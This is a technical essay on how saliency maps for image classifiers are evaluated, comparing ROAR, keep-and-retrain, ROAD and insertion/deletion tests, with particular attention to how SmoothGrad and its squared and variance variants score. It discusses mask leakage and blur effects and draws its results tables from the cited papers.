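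The version of the test that takes the least computation blanks out pixels and reruns the same network without retraining it. But a network trained on whole photographs has had no training on images with most of their pixels missing. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how much this matters in *Evaluating Feature Importance Estimates*, an early version of their benchmark paper, by deleting pixels at random from ImageNet photographs. With 90% of the pixels gone, the original network's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, while a new network trained on photographs with the same kind of damage reached 63.53%. The remaining tenth of the pixels therefore still held most of the information needed to tell the classes apart, and the original network's accuracy fell mainly because it had not been trained on such images. Even with 99% of the pixels gone, a new network reached 45.40%.

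A test on a fixed network therefore does little to distinguish good maps from bad ones. In *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, Srinivas and Fleuret (2019) found that blacking out the top pixels of several kinds of saliency map changed VGG-16's output about as much as blacking out random pixels. They attributed this to the many scattered artifacts that random deletion creates, and changed their test to delete the least important pixels instead.

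Hooker and colleagues also built an artificial problem with 16 inputs, only 4 of which carried information about the class. Because they knew which 4, they could compare the true ranking with a random one and with the worst possible one, which puts the uninformative inputs first. Without retraining, accuracy dropped quickly when they removed inputs in the worst order, as if those inputs were important. With retraining, accuracy held until they began removing the informative inputs. The example is good evidence for retraining, but it has no objects or neighbouring pixels, so it can't show how the test behaves on photographs.

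### The procedure

The test that came out of this is ROAR, short for "remove and retrain".

1. Train a ResNet-50 on the original images and compute a map for every training and test image. Each map explains the score of the class that the network predicts, before the final softmax step that turns scores into probabilities.
2. Rank the pixels of each image from the highest value in its map to the lowest.
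3. Replace the top 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of the pixels with the mean value of each colour channel.
4. Train five new ResNet-50s from scratch on the altered training images, and average their accuracy on the altered test images.

Lower accuracy means a better map. Hooker and colleagues ran this test on ImageNet (1.28 million training images), Birdsnap, which has bird photographs sorted by species (47,386), and Food 101, which has photographs of 101 dishes (75,750). Including a reverse version of the test, they made 540 altered datasets and trained five networks on each, for a total of 2,700 training runs.

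Two baselines rank the pixels without using the network. One uses a random order, and the other uses a Sobel filter, a fixed formula that gives high values to edges in the image. Any saliency map meant to describe a network ought to beat both.

The ROAR experiments averaged 15 noisy copies per image for the noise-averaged maps, fewer than the 50 at which SmoothGrad's pictures stop visibly improving. The sampling error of a 15-copy mean is about 1.8 times that of a 50-copy mean, which puts all three variants at a slight disadvantage. The disadvantage is the same for each variant, yet their results differ greatly.

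### The results

These are the accuracies, in per cent, after deleting the top 90% of pixels. All three noise-averaged maps use the vanilla gradient as their base method.

| Ranking | Birdsnap | Food 101 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 66.65 | 84.54 | 76.68 |
| Random | 38.12 | 68.37 | 63.53 |
| Edge filter | 44.33 | 69.58 | 65.94 |
| Vanilla gradient | 56.08 | 78.36 | 66.75 |
| SmoothGrad | 65.02 | 83.14 | 70.10 |
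| SmoothGrad-Squared | 12.40 | 8.34 | 11.09 |
| VarGrad | 9.23 | 15.69 | 10.41 |

On all three datasets, removing the pixels ranked highest by the vanilla gradient reduces the retrained model's accuracy less than removing random pixels does, and using SmoothGrad's ranking reduces it even less. On ImageNet, accuracy with SmoothGrad falls only from 72.08% when a tenth of the pixels are removed to 70.10% when nine tenths are removed. With SmoothGrad-Squared, it falls from 69.35% to 11.09% over the same range.

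On Birdsnap, a new network trained without the 90% of pixels that SmoothGrad ranks highest comes within two points of the accuracy of a network trained on full images. This is strange, because a map unrelated to the network it explains should score near the random baseline of 38.12%. SmoothGrad scores 27 points above that, so its ranking must be systematically putting useful pixels at the bottom.

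The other base methods mostly follow the same pattern. Squaring before averaging, or taking the variance, helps all of them a great deal. The best results on Birdsnap come from Guided Backprop, with an accuracy of 5.21% using SmoothGrad-Squared and 5.20% using VarGrad. The plain mean also helps Guided Backprop, lowering accuracy at 90% removal from 59.76% to 47.71% on Birdsnap and from 70.38% to 64.93% on ImageNet, but it still doesn't beat random. With the vanilla gradient and Integrated Gradients, the plain mean makes the score at 90% removal worse on every dataset.

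SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad get nearly the same scores on ImageNet, as expected if the mean gradient is small. But on Food 101 they differ by 7 points at 90% removal and by 13 points at 70%, so the square of the mean isn't always negligible.

Hooker and colleagues observed that the two winners, unlike the other methods, tend to remove whole objects. A NeurIPS reviewer, in comments published with the paper, complained that they had described the difference without explaining it, and suspected that the test might favour coarse maps over fine ones. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, later found evidence that blocky masks do have an advantage.

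### Does the sign explain it?

The ranking in step 2 keeps the signs, so a pixel with a large negative derivative ranks below pixels that have no effect and is among the last to be deleted. Yet such a pixel can matter a great deal, as with the dark ball on a bright background described by Smilkov and colleagues. SmoothGrad-Squared might therefore owe its success to the squaring alone.

Hooker and colleagues checked this by squaring a single map, with no noisy copies. Squaring ranks pixels in the same order as taking absolute values, so it amounts to ignoring the sign. All three base methods improved and became slightly better than random. Guided Backprop gained most clearly, by 8.43 points at 90% removal. But SmoothGrad-Squared is about 50 points better than random on ImageNet, so the sign explains why the raw maps do worse than random, but not why SmoothGrad-Squared does so much better.

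Other work also suggests that a single gradient is a poor guide, even when only its size is considered. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli used a related test, DiffROAR, to check the assumption that larger gradients mark the features that separate the classes. On four image benchmarks, they found that ordinary networks "may grossly violate" this assumption, while networks trained to resist malicious changes to their inputs satisfy it reasonably well.

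A plausible reason for the rest of the gain is that the average is better at finding useless pixels. Deleting the 90% of pixels with the largest squared values leaves the tenth whose derivatives are closest to zero. In a single map, many of those derivatives may be near zero only because they fluctuate and happen to cross zero at this image. Such pixels could be as useful as any others, which would explain why a single squared map does hardly better than random. If a pixel's derivative stays near zero on all 15 noisy copies, the network is much more likely to be ignoring it. Hooker and colleagues don't offer this explanation and say the gap between the variants deserves more research.

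The experiments lack an obvious control, which is to average first and square afterwards, ranking pixels by the absolute value of SmoothGrad. This would keep the benefit of ignoring the sign and most of the benefit of averaging, but a pixel whose derivative swings between 3 and −3 would still average to zero and stay in the image. If this version matched SmoothGrad-Squared, the original SmoothGrad would be a good map whose pixels ROAR had ranked in the wrong order. If it did much worse, the fluctuation itself would seem to carry information about a pixel's importance.

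Hooker and colleagues report squaring only for single maps. Song and colleagues ran both versions, with 15 noisy copies each, on CIFAR-10, photographs of house numbers and another collection of bird photographs. But they were studying something else, and they plot each method's accuracy without discussing this comparison. They also stopped at 50% removal, well short of the point where Hooker and colleagues found the largest gaps. So it remains unclear how much of the advantage depends on squaring before averaging rather than after.

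Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, go further and treat the sign problem as a basic flaw in ROAR. They argue that a feature can count against one class because it is even better evidence for another. Suppose two species of gull both have grey wings, but grey wings are more typical of the second. A map for the first species may then give the wings a negative value, although grey wings still rule out most other birds. ROAR deletes the positive evidence but leaves the wings, and the new network learns to use them.

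They also prove that softmax can produce negative values for features that support the right class. For example, if the correct class and its only rival start with equal scores, a feature that adds 1 to the correct class's score and 2 to the rival's lowers the correct class's probability from 50% to 27%. This can't explain the results of Hooker and colleagues, who computed their maps from the scores before softmax, but the gull argument and the dark ball still apply.

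### Keeping the top pixels instead

Hooker and colleagues also ran the reverse test, which far fewer people cite. Keep-and-retrain keeps the highest-ranked pixels, replaces all the others with the channel mean, and trains new networks on the resulting images. Higher accuracy is better in this test. The following results are for keeping only the top 10% of pixels.

| Ranking | Birdsnap | Food 101 | ImageNet |
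|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 37.24 | 68.13 | 63.60 |
| Edge filter | 44.81 | 69.08 | 65.79 |
| Vanilla gradient | 57.51 | 78.82 | 67.63 |
| SmoothGrad | 64.64 | 83.30 | 70.47 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 55.32 | 73.05 | 63.25 |
| VarGrad | 55.03 | 74.24 | 53.38 |

The order of the variants reverses. SmoothGrad now ranks first on every dataset, improving on the vanilla gradient by 3 to 7 points. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad do worse than the vanilla gradient on every dataset, and on ImageNet SmoothGrad-Squared does no better than random. VarGrad's 53.38% on ImageNet looks odd, because VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared are within a tenth of a point of each other when 30% of the pixels are kept, so that one number is weak evidence.

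SmoothGrad's lead also depends on how much of the image remains. On Birdsnap, it is ahead of SmoothGrad-Squared at every level. On ImageNet, the two are tied when half the pixels remain, and SmoothGrad-Squared is 1.5 points ahead when 90% remain.

We can estimate the noise in these figures from the random baseline, because keeping a random tenth of the pixels is the same experiment as deleting a random nine tenths. The two results differ by 0.88 points on Birdsnap, 0.24 on Food 101 and 0.07 on ImageNet. Most of the gaps between methods in both tables are much larger.

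Deleting the top 90% of an image's pixels leaves the bottom tenth of the ranking, so the same comparison gives each method one score for its top tenth and one for its bottom tenth. For SmoothGrad, these scores are 64.64% and 65.02% on Birdsnap, 83.30% and 83.14% on Food 101, and 70.47% and 70.10% on ImageNet. A new network learns about equally well from the most positive pixels and the most negative ones, and much better from either than from random pixels.

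ROAR treats the most negative pixels as the least important, but SmoothGrad's extreme values of either sign fall on pixels that are useful for the task. These pixels are more useful than those picked out by the extreme values of the vanilla gradient, whose two scores on Birdsnap are 57.51% and 56.08%. On these numbers, SmoothGrad fails in ROAR because its signed values don't rank pixels from important to unimportant, not because it picks out unimportant pixels.

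The sign is sometimes more informative than this. Cai and colleagues ran both tests with Integrated Gradients and found that keeping the top tenth gave accuracy more than 20% higher than keeping the bottom tenth. When they deleted pixels in order of absolute value, accuracy fell to 6% below that of random deletion. Srinivas and Fleuret also point out that turning a handwritten 8 into a 3 by removing the right strokes requires signs. The version of their maps that discards signs did well in ROAR but poorly on this task.

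On Birdsnap, SmoothGrad-Squared scores 55.32% with its top tenth of pixels, which is a fairly good selection, and 12.40% with its bottom tenth, which is nearly worthless. It therefore separates useful pixels from useless ones far better than SmoothGrad does. However, the signed SmoothGrad map is better for finding the smallest set of pixels from which a network can still recognise the bird, so neither ranking is best on both tests.

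Hooker and colleagues interpret the disagreement differently. Because keep-and-retrain gives a narrower range of accuracies, they conclude that finding pixels worth keeping is easier than finding the pixels whose removal lowers accuracy most. They therefore consider ROAR the more discriminating test and base their conclusions on it. But an easier test can still be fair, and the range for keep-and-retrain is wide enough to interpret. When a tenth of the pixels are kept on Birdsnap, SmoothGrad leads SmoothGrad-Squared by 9 points and random selection by 27.

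Cai and colleagues argue the opposite, that keeping pixels is the more reliable test. ROAR tests whether a map has found all the pixels relevant to the task, so overlooking a single source of information can ruin its score. Keep-and-retrain only tests whether the top-ranked pixels are influential. This seems more reasonable, since a network may not use all the useful information in an image. But it penalizes omissions only lightly, and a map that finds just one of two clues, each sufficient on its own, gets a full score.

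### Redundancy and the second network

Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that redundant inputs can defeat ROAR. Their example is a decision stump, a model that uses only one input. Suppose it has four inputs to choose from. A and D are identical copies of the answer, B and C are noise, and the stump uses A. A perfectly faithful map gives A a value of 1 and the others 0, which leaves B, C and D tied. If the tie is broken so that D ranks last, deleting the top two inputs removes A and B, and a retrained model can use D to stay perfectly accurate. A random ranking deletes both A and D in one case out of six, which lowers average accuracy to about 92% if the two classes are equally common. ROAR therefore scores the random ranking above the correct one.

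They propose computing the map again after each retraining, which would catch D once the new model starts to use it. They decided this would take too much computation for their own experiments and was also unnecessary, because all inputs can contribute to a deep network's output. But a network that can use every pixel may not do so. A reviewer of Hooker and colleagues' paper asked about such a case, a network that classifies handwritten digits by looking only at telltale pixels in the corner. A faithful map would highlight the corner. If the corner is deleted, a new network learns to read the digits, so accuracy stays high and the faithful map gets a bad score, worse than that of a map that wrongly highlighted the digit as well.

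Photographs are also highly redundant. A model retrained with only a random tenth of the pixels still reached 63.53% accuracy, so a small drop in accuracy doesn't prove that the deleted pixels were useless.

A more basic problem is that the retrained networks aren't the network that the maps explain. Hooker and colleagues accept this, but argue that when accuracy does drop, the deleted pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. This is a fair argument for SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, whose drops are huge, so long as the drop comes from losing the information in the deleted pixels and not from the shape of the deleted region. It applies less to the methods that do worse than a random choice of pixels. The same reviewer wanted the paper to state more clearly what ROAR measures, since people usually use a saliency map to learn how their existing model makes decisions.

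Srinivas and Fleuret, who used ROAR within a year of its first appearance, raised similar doubts. They ran it on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and included SmoothGrad-Squared in the comparison with their own method because it had been among the best in the original experiments. Their method did best, but they called the test imperfect because a retrained network can use cues that the original network ignored and can also learn from the positions of the missing pixels.

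Cai and colleagues suggest a compromise that stays closer to the original network. They keep the top-ranked pixels, freeze all the layers that extract features from the image, and retrain only the last layer, which turns those features into class scores. The frozen layers can't learn to detect anything new, so a redundant clue that the original network never picked up helps little. Using a tenth of the data and a tenth of the training time also makes this a hundred times faster than full retraining.

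## Information leaking through the mask, and the ROAD correction

ROAR uses a retrained network's accuracy to measure how much the remaining pixels reveal about the class. But the pattern of missing pixels, called the mask, can also reveal the class. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Feature Attribution*, studied how this leakage distorts the test and proposed a way to hide the mask. When they hid it, SmoothGrad applied to Integrated Gradients moved from last to first among the four Integrated Gradients maps they compared.

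### Reading the class from the hole

In one example, images in one class have an object on the left, and images in the other have an object on the right. A good map ranks the object's pixels highest, so ROAR replaces the object with a flat patch of the mean colour. A new network trained on these images can learn to classify every image correctly from which side the patch is on. Accuracy then doesn't fall, so the map gets the worst possible score even though it found exactly the right pixels.

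Something similar could happen with photographs. If a map accurately highlights a heron, removing the highlighted pixels leaves a heron-shaped hole, which may identify the bird almost as well as the pixels did. The maps in ROAR also explain whichever class the original network predicts, so the same photograph would get a different map if the network predicted "gull" instead of "heron". The mask can therefore reveal the original network's prediction to the new network.

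Rong and colleagues also describe a useless map that would benefit from leakage. It ranks pixels from top to bottom for one class and from bottom to top for the other, regardless of what the picture contains. In keep-and-retrain, where higher accuracy means a better map, it gets a perfect score.

### Feature information and mask information

Rong and colleagues use mutual information to separate the two sources of accuracy. $I(A;B)$ is the number of bits by which knowing $A$ reduces the uncertainty about $B$. With two equally common classes, a classifier can only guess if the image carries 0 bits about the class, and can be perfectly accurate if it carries 1 bit. With half a bit, the best possible classifier gets between 75% and 89% right.

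Write $C$ for the class, $M$ for the mask and $x'$ for the altered image. Then

$$I(x';C) = I(C;x' \mid M) + I(C;M) - I(C;M \mid x').$$

The left side is the total information the altered image contains about the class, which determines how accurate a retrained network can be. On the right, the feature information $I(C;x' \mid M)$ is what the image adds when the mask is already known, and the mask information $I(C;M)$ is what the mask provides by itself. The last term, called the mitigator, is what the mask would add if the altered image were already known.

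If the filled pixels are easy to spot, anyone can work out the mask from the image. The mitigator is then zero, and all the mask information counts towards accuracy. Filling the pixels in a way that hides the mask makes the mitigator larger, so it cancels some or all of the mask information.

The table shows this for the left-right example. It compares a good map, which deletes the half with the object, with a bad map, which deletes the empty half. "Hidden" filling continues the background so well that nobody could find the hole. All values are in bits.

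| Deleted half | Filling | Outcome | Feature information | Mask information | Mitigator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | Mean colour | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Empty | Mean colour | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Object | Hidden | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Empty | Hidden | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The good and bad maps get the same result with mean filling. With hidden filling, accuracy drops to chance for the good map and stays perfect for the bad one, as it should.

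Rong and colleagues say the test should measure only the feature information. But in this example that term is zero in every row, even when the whole object is still visible, because the mask already determines the class and the pixels can't add anything. Hidden filling therefore fixes the test here without isolating the feature information.

### How much leaks on CIFAR-10

To measure the leakage, Rong and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and computed eight kinds of saliency map, using Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop, each either plain or combined with SmoothGrad, SmoothGrad-Squared or VarGrad. They then trained another ResNet-18 on the masks alone, without pixel values. It reached almost 80% accuracy on masks from Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad, compared with about 85% for a network trained on full images.

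This accuracy is higher than the same map produced in ROAR itself, where networks trained on the altered images, with mean-filled holes and all other pixels intact, never got above 75.6%. The masks alone could therefore account for all of SmoothGrad's poor score on this dataset.

Leakage matters only if a network can also find the mask in the altered image. Rong and colleagues trained a small network with three convolutional layers to label each pixel as original or filled, and it made almost no mistakes with mean filling. The mitigator is therefore close to zero in ROAR.

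They don't explain why SmoothGrad's masks leak so much. One plausible reason is that averaging removes speckle that varies arbitrarily from image to image and leaves a more regular pattern. That would make the map easier for a person to read, but it would also help a network get information from the shape of the removed region.

Leakage could also explain why new networks learned about equally well from SmoothGrad's top and bottom tenths of pixels on Birdsnap. The map's signs may put useful pixels at both ends of the ranking, but informative masks would also raise accuracy at both ends. Rong and colleagues ran the mask-only test on CIFAR-10 but not on Birdsnap, so we don't know how much each explanation contributes.

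However, leakage can't explain why SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did so well in ROAR. Leakage keeps accuracy up, which counts against a map, and these two did well because accuracy fell far below the level for random removal. A random mask carries no information about the class, so any leakage from their masks would have reduced their lead over random removal. Leakage may still account for part of the gap between them and plain SmoothGrad.

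### Hiding the hole

To correct the leak, Rong and colleagues replace each removed pixel with a weighted mean of its eight neighbours, giving each of the four direct neighbours a weight of 1/6 and each of the four diagonal neighbours 1/12. Some of these neighbours are usually missing too, so they write one equation for each missing pixel and solve all the equations together. They then add a little random noise, with a standard deviation of 0.1, because otherwise a network could learn to spot pixels that are exact averages of their neighbours.

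Filling pixels from their neighbours works because neighbouring pixels are usually similar. On CIFAR-10, the correlation is 0.89 between direct neighbours and 0.82 between diagonal ones. The pixels filled this way were much harder to identify than mean-filled ones for the network trained to detect filled pixels, though it could still identify some.

Rong and colleagues also tried filling the holes with a generative network, which hid them even better. But the network sometimes added false details, such as new patterns on a dog's body, and left artifacts when 90% of the pixels were missing. It also needed its own training and tuning, so they recommended the simpler method.

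Duan, Li and colleagues object to neighbour filling in *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* because the filled pixels still have real values, which may affect the prediction. Neighbour filling also restores scattered pixels more accurately than large patches, so it may favour blurry maps, whose masks are more compact.

### Agreement between the tests, and dropping retraining

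Rong and colleagues judged the ROAD correction mainly by whether different versions of the test rank the eight maps in the same order. They compared removing the most relevant pixels first, as in ROAR, with removing the least relevant first, as in keep-and-retrain, and they compared results with and without retraining. The table gives rank correlations on CIFAR-10, where 1 means the same order, 0 no relation and −1 the reverse order.

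| Rankings compared | Mean filling | Neighbour filling |
|---|---|---|
| Most relevant first and least relevant first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Most relevant first and least relevant first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| With and without retraining, most relevant first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With and without retraining, least relevant first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

These figures come from the paper's appendix, and the main text gives slightly different values for the same comparisons.

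With mean filling, removing the most important pixels first gives a ranking unrelated to the one from removing the least important first. Leakage would have this effect because it raises accuracy in both tests, and high accuracy counts against a map in the first test but in its favour in the second. With neighbour filling, the two rankings agree fairly well.

Rong and colleagues dropped retraining because it hardly changed the ranking once the holes left by removed pixels were hidden. They called the resulting test ROAD, short for "remove and debias". In one set of timings, evaluating a map took 33 seconds with ROAD and 65 minutes with ROAR.

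The high correlations mean that the methods rank in much the same order with and without retraining, but the accuracies differ a lot. For SmoothGrad applied to Integrated Gradients, with the top-ranked half of the pixels filled in from their neighbours, a retrained network reached 67.5% and the original network only 45.6%. The original network therefore still has trouble with unfamiliar images. On CIFAR-10 this seems to affect the maps similarly enough to leave their order mostly intact, but that might not be true elsewhere.

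### What changes for noise averaging

Rong and colleagues ranked the four maps based on Integrated Gradients using retraining, with up to half of the pixels removed. When they removed the most relevant pixels first and used mean filling, plain Integrated Gradients ranked highest, followed by VarGrad, SmoothGrad-Squared and SmoothGrad. With neighbour filling, SmoothGrad ranked highest, followed by plain Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad. The order was the same when they removed the least relevant pixels first.

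On CIFAR-10, the squared and variance versions didn't beat plain Integrated Gradients even with the original mean filling, so the new filling can't explain why they lack the large advantage they had in ROAR. CIFAR-10 images are much smaller than those Hooker and colleagues used, and the comparison stops at 50% removal, while the largest gaps in ROAR appeared at 90%.

The results for Guided Backprop are different. SmoothGrad-Squared applied to Guided Backprop is among the best maps in ROAD, along with plain Integrated Gradients and its SmoothGrad version. Rong and colleagues list VarGrad applied to Guided Backprop among both the best and the worst. They may have meant to list SmoothGrad applied to Guided Backprop among the worst, since it does badly in their published accuracies.

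The following table compares SmoothGrad over the two base methods by accuracy, in per cent, after replacing half of the pixels. A good map should give low accuracy when the top-ranked half is replaced and high accuracy when the bottom-ranked half is.

| Test | Integrated Gradients, top half | Integrated Gradients, bottom half | Guided Backprop, top half | Guided Backprop, bottom half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
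| Retrained, mean filling | 74.95 | 81.34 | 73.37 | 69.83 |
| Retrained, neighbour filling | 67.52 | 81.31 | 70.47 | 69.82 |
| Not retrained, mean filling | 14.67 | 57.59 | 48.52 | 46.93 |
| Not retrained, neighbour filling (ROAD) | 45.63 | 80.97 | 64.82 | 59.69 |

In ROAD, SmoothGrad over Integrated Gradients separates important pixels from unimportant ones very well. Replacing the half it ranks lower reduces accuracy by less than 4 points from the original 84.5%, while replacing the top half reduces it by 39 points. With Guided Backprop as the base method, replacing the lower-ranked half reduces accuracy more than replacing the top half in all four tests. The same averaging can therefore produce one of the best maps or one of the worst, depending on the base method.

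None of the eight maps uses the vanilla gradient as its base, so these experiments don't test SmoothGrad in its most common form.

### Food 101 and other networks

Rong and colleagues repeated the experiment with a ResNet-50 on Food 101, one of the three datasets in the original ROAR experiments. With neighbour filling, retraining again made little difference, and the rankings with and without it had a correlation of 0.81 for either order of removal. But the rankings from the two orders of removal agreed much less than on CIFAR-10. Neighbour filling raised their correlation from −0.26 to 0.26 with retraining but lowered it from 0.32 to −0.03 without retraining, so the two rankings are almost uncorrelated in ROAD itself.

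Rong and colleagues call this a slight decrease and point out that the accuracy curves on Food 101 are often so close that tiny differences change the ranking. They add that perfect agreement may not be desirable, since one map may be better at finding important pixels and another at finding unimportant ones. Both points are reasonable, but they weaken the original argument for ROAD, which relied on the two orders agreeing. On Food 101, ROAD can replace retraining with the same filling and takes less computation, but it doesn't give a ranking that holds for both orders.

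Duan and colleagues tested consistency more widely, across six network architectures and four datasets ranging from satellite images to photographs of food. Map rankings often changed completely between settings but stayed stable between checkpoints of a single training run. ROAD was no more consistent than simple baselines. SmoothGrad was not among the eight methods they tested, so these results are evidence about ROAD's reliability, not about noise averaging. *Spectral-Spatial Interpretation* (2026), which uses ROAD on satellite images of burn scars, presents it as a way to reduce some removal artifacts but not eliminate every shift in the data.

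SmoothGrad's first place on CIFAR-10 is therefore good evidence that its last place in ROAR came largely from how the removed pixels were filled in. It is weaker evidence that SmoothGrad is the best of these maps on other images.

### Insertion and deletion

Many researchers use simpler tests on a fixed network. A deletion test blanks out pixels, starting with the highest-ranked, and tracks the probability the network gives to the class. A good map makes the probability fall quickly, so a smaller area under the curve is better. An insertion test starts with a blank or blurred image and restores the highest-ranked pixels first, so a larger area is better.

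*A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods* (Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 methods this way on 5,000 ImageNet photographs and three networks: a ResNet-50, a transformer called ViT-Base, and the image half of CLIP, a transformer trained to match pictures with captions. SmoothGrad averaged 25 noisy copies with a noise level of 0.15, which is 15% of the range if pixel values run from 0 to 1. For Integrated Gradients, the study averaged only five copies. Each cell gives the score without averaging, then with it.

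| Network | Base method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Vanilla gradient | 0.187, 0.564 | 0.086, 0.083 |
| ResNet-50 | Integrated Gradients | 0.320, 0.501 | 0.055, 0.058 |
| ViT-Base | Vanilla gradient | 0.257, 0.406 | 0.163, 0.142 |
| ViT-Base | Integrated Gradients | 0.404, 0.493 | 0.143, 0.150 |
| CLIP | Vanilla gradient | 0.173, 0.360 | 0.093, 0.067 |
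| CLIP | Integrated Gradients | 0.298, 0.397 | 0.068, 0.068 |

Averaging raises the insertion score in all six cases and triples it for the vanilla gradient on the ResNet-50. The deletion scores change much less, and with Integrated Gradients they don't improve.

The results for Grad-CAM suggest that part of SmoothGrad's gain on insertion may come from highlighting patches instead of specks, whether or not it has found more important pixels. Grad-CAM computes a coarse map at a late layer and enlarges it, so it highlights whole regions. On the ResNet-50 it has the best insertion score of the 11 methods, 0.630, and the worst deletion score, 0.165. A network can recognise a coherent patch once it is restored, while deleting scattered specks can ruin an image even when the specks are on unimportant pixels.

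The gain also disappears on many medical images. Kowsar and colleagues ran the same tests with ResNet-50 networks on ten medical datasets, including blood cells, retinas and organ scans. SmoothGrad's insertion score was higher than the vanilla gradient's on five and lower on the other five. Its deletion score was better on seven, mostly by small amounts. On two datasets, the network gave nearly every image the same label, but the insertion results are still evenly split without those two.

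*What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) gives a less favourable result for transformers, comparing a new method with several older ones on a ViT-B/16. On insertion, the new method beats SmoothGrad by 32 points, a single gradient multiplied by the image by 30, and Integrated Gradients by 18. SmoothGrad therefore does slightly worse than one unaveraged gradient times the image and much worse than Integrated Gradients, although Kowsar and colleagues found that SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients tied on insertion on ViT-Base. Such disagreements are not surprising, since *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* notes that these scores depend on how many pixels the test changes at a time, what replaces them, and whether it tracks the predicted class or the true one.

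### Smaller changes and other scores

In *NoiseGrad*, Bykov, Hedström and colleagues used faithfulness correlation, which measures how well the total importance of a set of pixels predicts how much the output changes when those pixels are altered. On 256 images of handwritten digits on photographic backgrounds, the vanilla gradient scored 0.341 and SmoothGrad, at the usual noise level of 10 to 20%, scored 0.347. The scores had a standard deviation of about 0.155 across images, which gives each average a standard error of about 0.01, so the difference is too small to mean much.

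Bykov and colleagues' own method, NoiseGrad, adds random noise to the network's weights instead of the image, and scored 0.364. Combining both kinds of noise gave 0.370. These gains are also small. They also found that the network's accuracy on the noisy copies drops significantly at the recommended noise level. They suggest that SmoothGrad works partly by collecting gradients near the boundary between classes, where the score changes fastest. If so, its maps show what would change the network's answer as well as what supports the answer it gave.

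The benchmark by Kowsar and colleagues also includes infidelity. Averaging the vanilla gradient improved infidelity from 0.087 to 0.075 on the ResNet-50, barely changed it on ViT-Base, and worsened it from 0.139 to 0.150 on CLIP. They also measured how much a map changes when the image changes slightly. SmoothGrad was the least stable of the 11 methods on all three networks, whereas Bykov and colleagues found it more stable than the vanilla gradient. Random noise can make two SmoothGrad maps differ, but this probably doesn't fully explain the instability, because Integrated Gradients became more stable with only five noisy copies.

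SmoothGrad's best result comes from a test that deletes no pixels. Nieradzik, Stephani and Keuper (2024), in *Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs*, argue that blanked-out pixels can look like a new object to the network. They instead change pixels slightly, by one to eight grey levels out of 255 in their examples, in the direction that the gradient indicates is most harmful to the network's answer. They then switch pixels between their altered and original values in the order the map ranks them. SmoothGrad came out best of the 16 maps they compared across 15 combinations of dataset and convolutional network.

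Choosing the changes by gradient probably favours gradient maps over other kinds, such as Grad-CAM. But it should favour the vanilla gradient at least as much as SmoothGrad, so it doesn't easily explain why SmoothGrad did better. The gradient's sign might explain it, because the changes rely on large gradients of either sign, and a ranking that keeps the sign would put the large negative ones last.

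## Whether removal tests reward blur

The damage from removing pixels depends on whether they are scattered or grouped together. Song and colleagues measured this with two masks that contain no information about any network. One removes pixels at random positions, and the other removes a single random rectangle of the same area. They applied both to CUB-200, a set of photographs of 200 bird species, and retrained a ResNet-50 on the masked images. The table gives its accuracy in per cent.

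| Share removed | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pixels | 75.56 | 72.69 | 70.99 | 67.72 | 61.95 |
| Random rectangle | 65.86 | 43.84 | 28.15 | 17.05 | 5.33 |

The 57-point gap at 90% removal is larger than SmoothGrad-Squared's lead over random deletion in the original ROAR experiments, which was about 50 points on ImageNet and 26 on Birdsnap. The rectangle would therefore get an excellent ROAR score as a saliency map.

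Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are usually similar, so keeping a tenth of the pixels, spread evenly over a picture of a bird, still gives a rough view of the whole bird. A rectangular mask removes everything in its area. Leakage can't explain the gap between the two masks, because neither depends on the class.

The rectangle has another advantage at high removal rates. To cover 90% of an image, it has to span at least 90% of the width and height, so it always covers the middle, which is usually where the bird is. Part of the gap at 90% therefore comes from covering the bird. This matters less at 10% removal, where the rectangle can miss the middle entirely and still lowers accuracy by about 10 points more than removing scattered pixels does.

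### What blurring cannot add

The rectangle led Song and colleagues to suspect that blurring a real map would improve its ROAR score by making its mask more compact. That would be a problem for ROAR because blurring can't add information about the network. According to the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, no calculation performed on a message can increase the information it contains about its source. Anyone can blur a finished saliency map without access to the network, so the blurred map can't contain anything about the network that the original lacked.

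In symbols, let $E$ be the network and explanation method, $X$ the image, $A$ the finished map and $\tilde{A}$ the filtered map. Then

$$I(E; A \mid X) \ge I(E; \tilde{A} \mid X),$$

where $I$ is mutual information and the condition on $X$ means that both maps explain the same image.

Song and colleagues conjecture that a filter can improve a map's ROAR score while removing information about the network. An invented two-pixel case shows how this could happen. Suppose pixel 1 always reveals which of two equally common classes is correct, while pixel 2 agrees with the correct class 75% of the time. One network relies on pixel 1 and another on pixel 2, and a faithful map gives a 1 to whichever pixel the network uses. A max filter replaces each value with the largest value in its neighbourhood, so both pixels get a 1. The test removes one pixel, choosing pixel 1 if there is a tie.

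| Network relies on | Original map | Retrained accuracy | Filtered map | Retrained accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel 1 | (1, 0) | 75% | (1, 1) | 75% |
| Pixel 2 | (0, 1) | 100% | (1, 1) | 75% |

The original map shows which pixel the network uses. The filtered map is the same for both networks, so it cannot show which pixel either one uses. Yet average accuracy after retraining is 75% for the filtered map and 87.5% for the original. ROAR treats lower accuracy as better, so the filtered map scores better.

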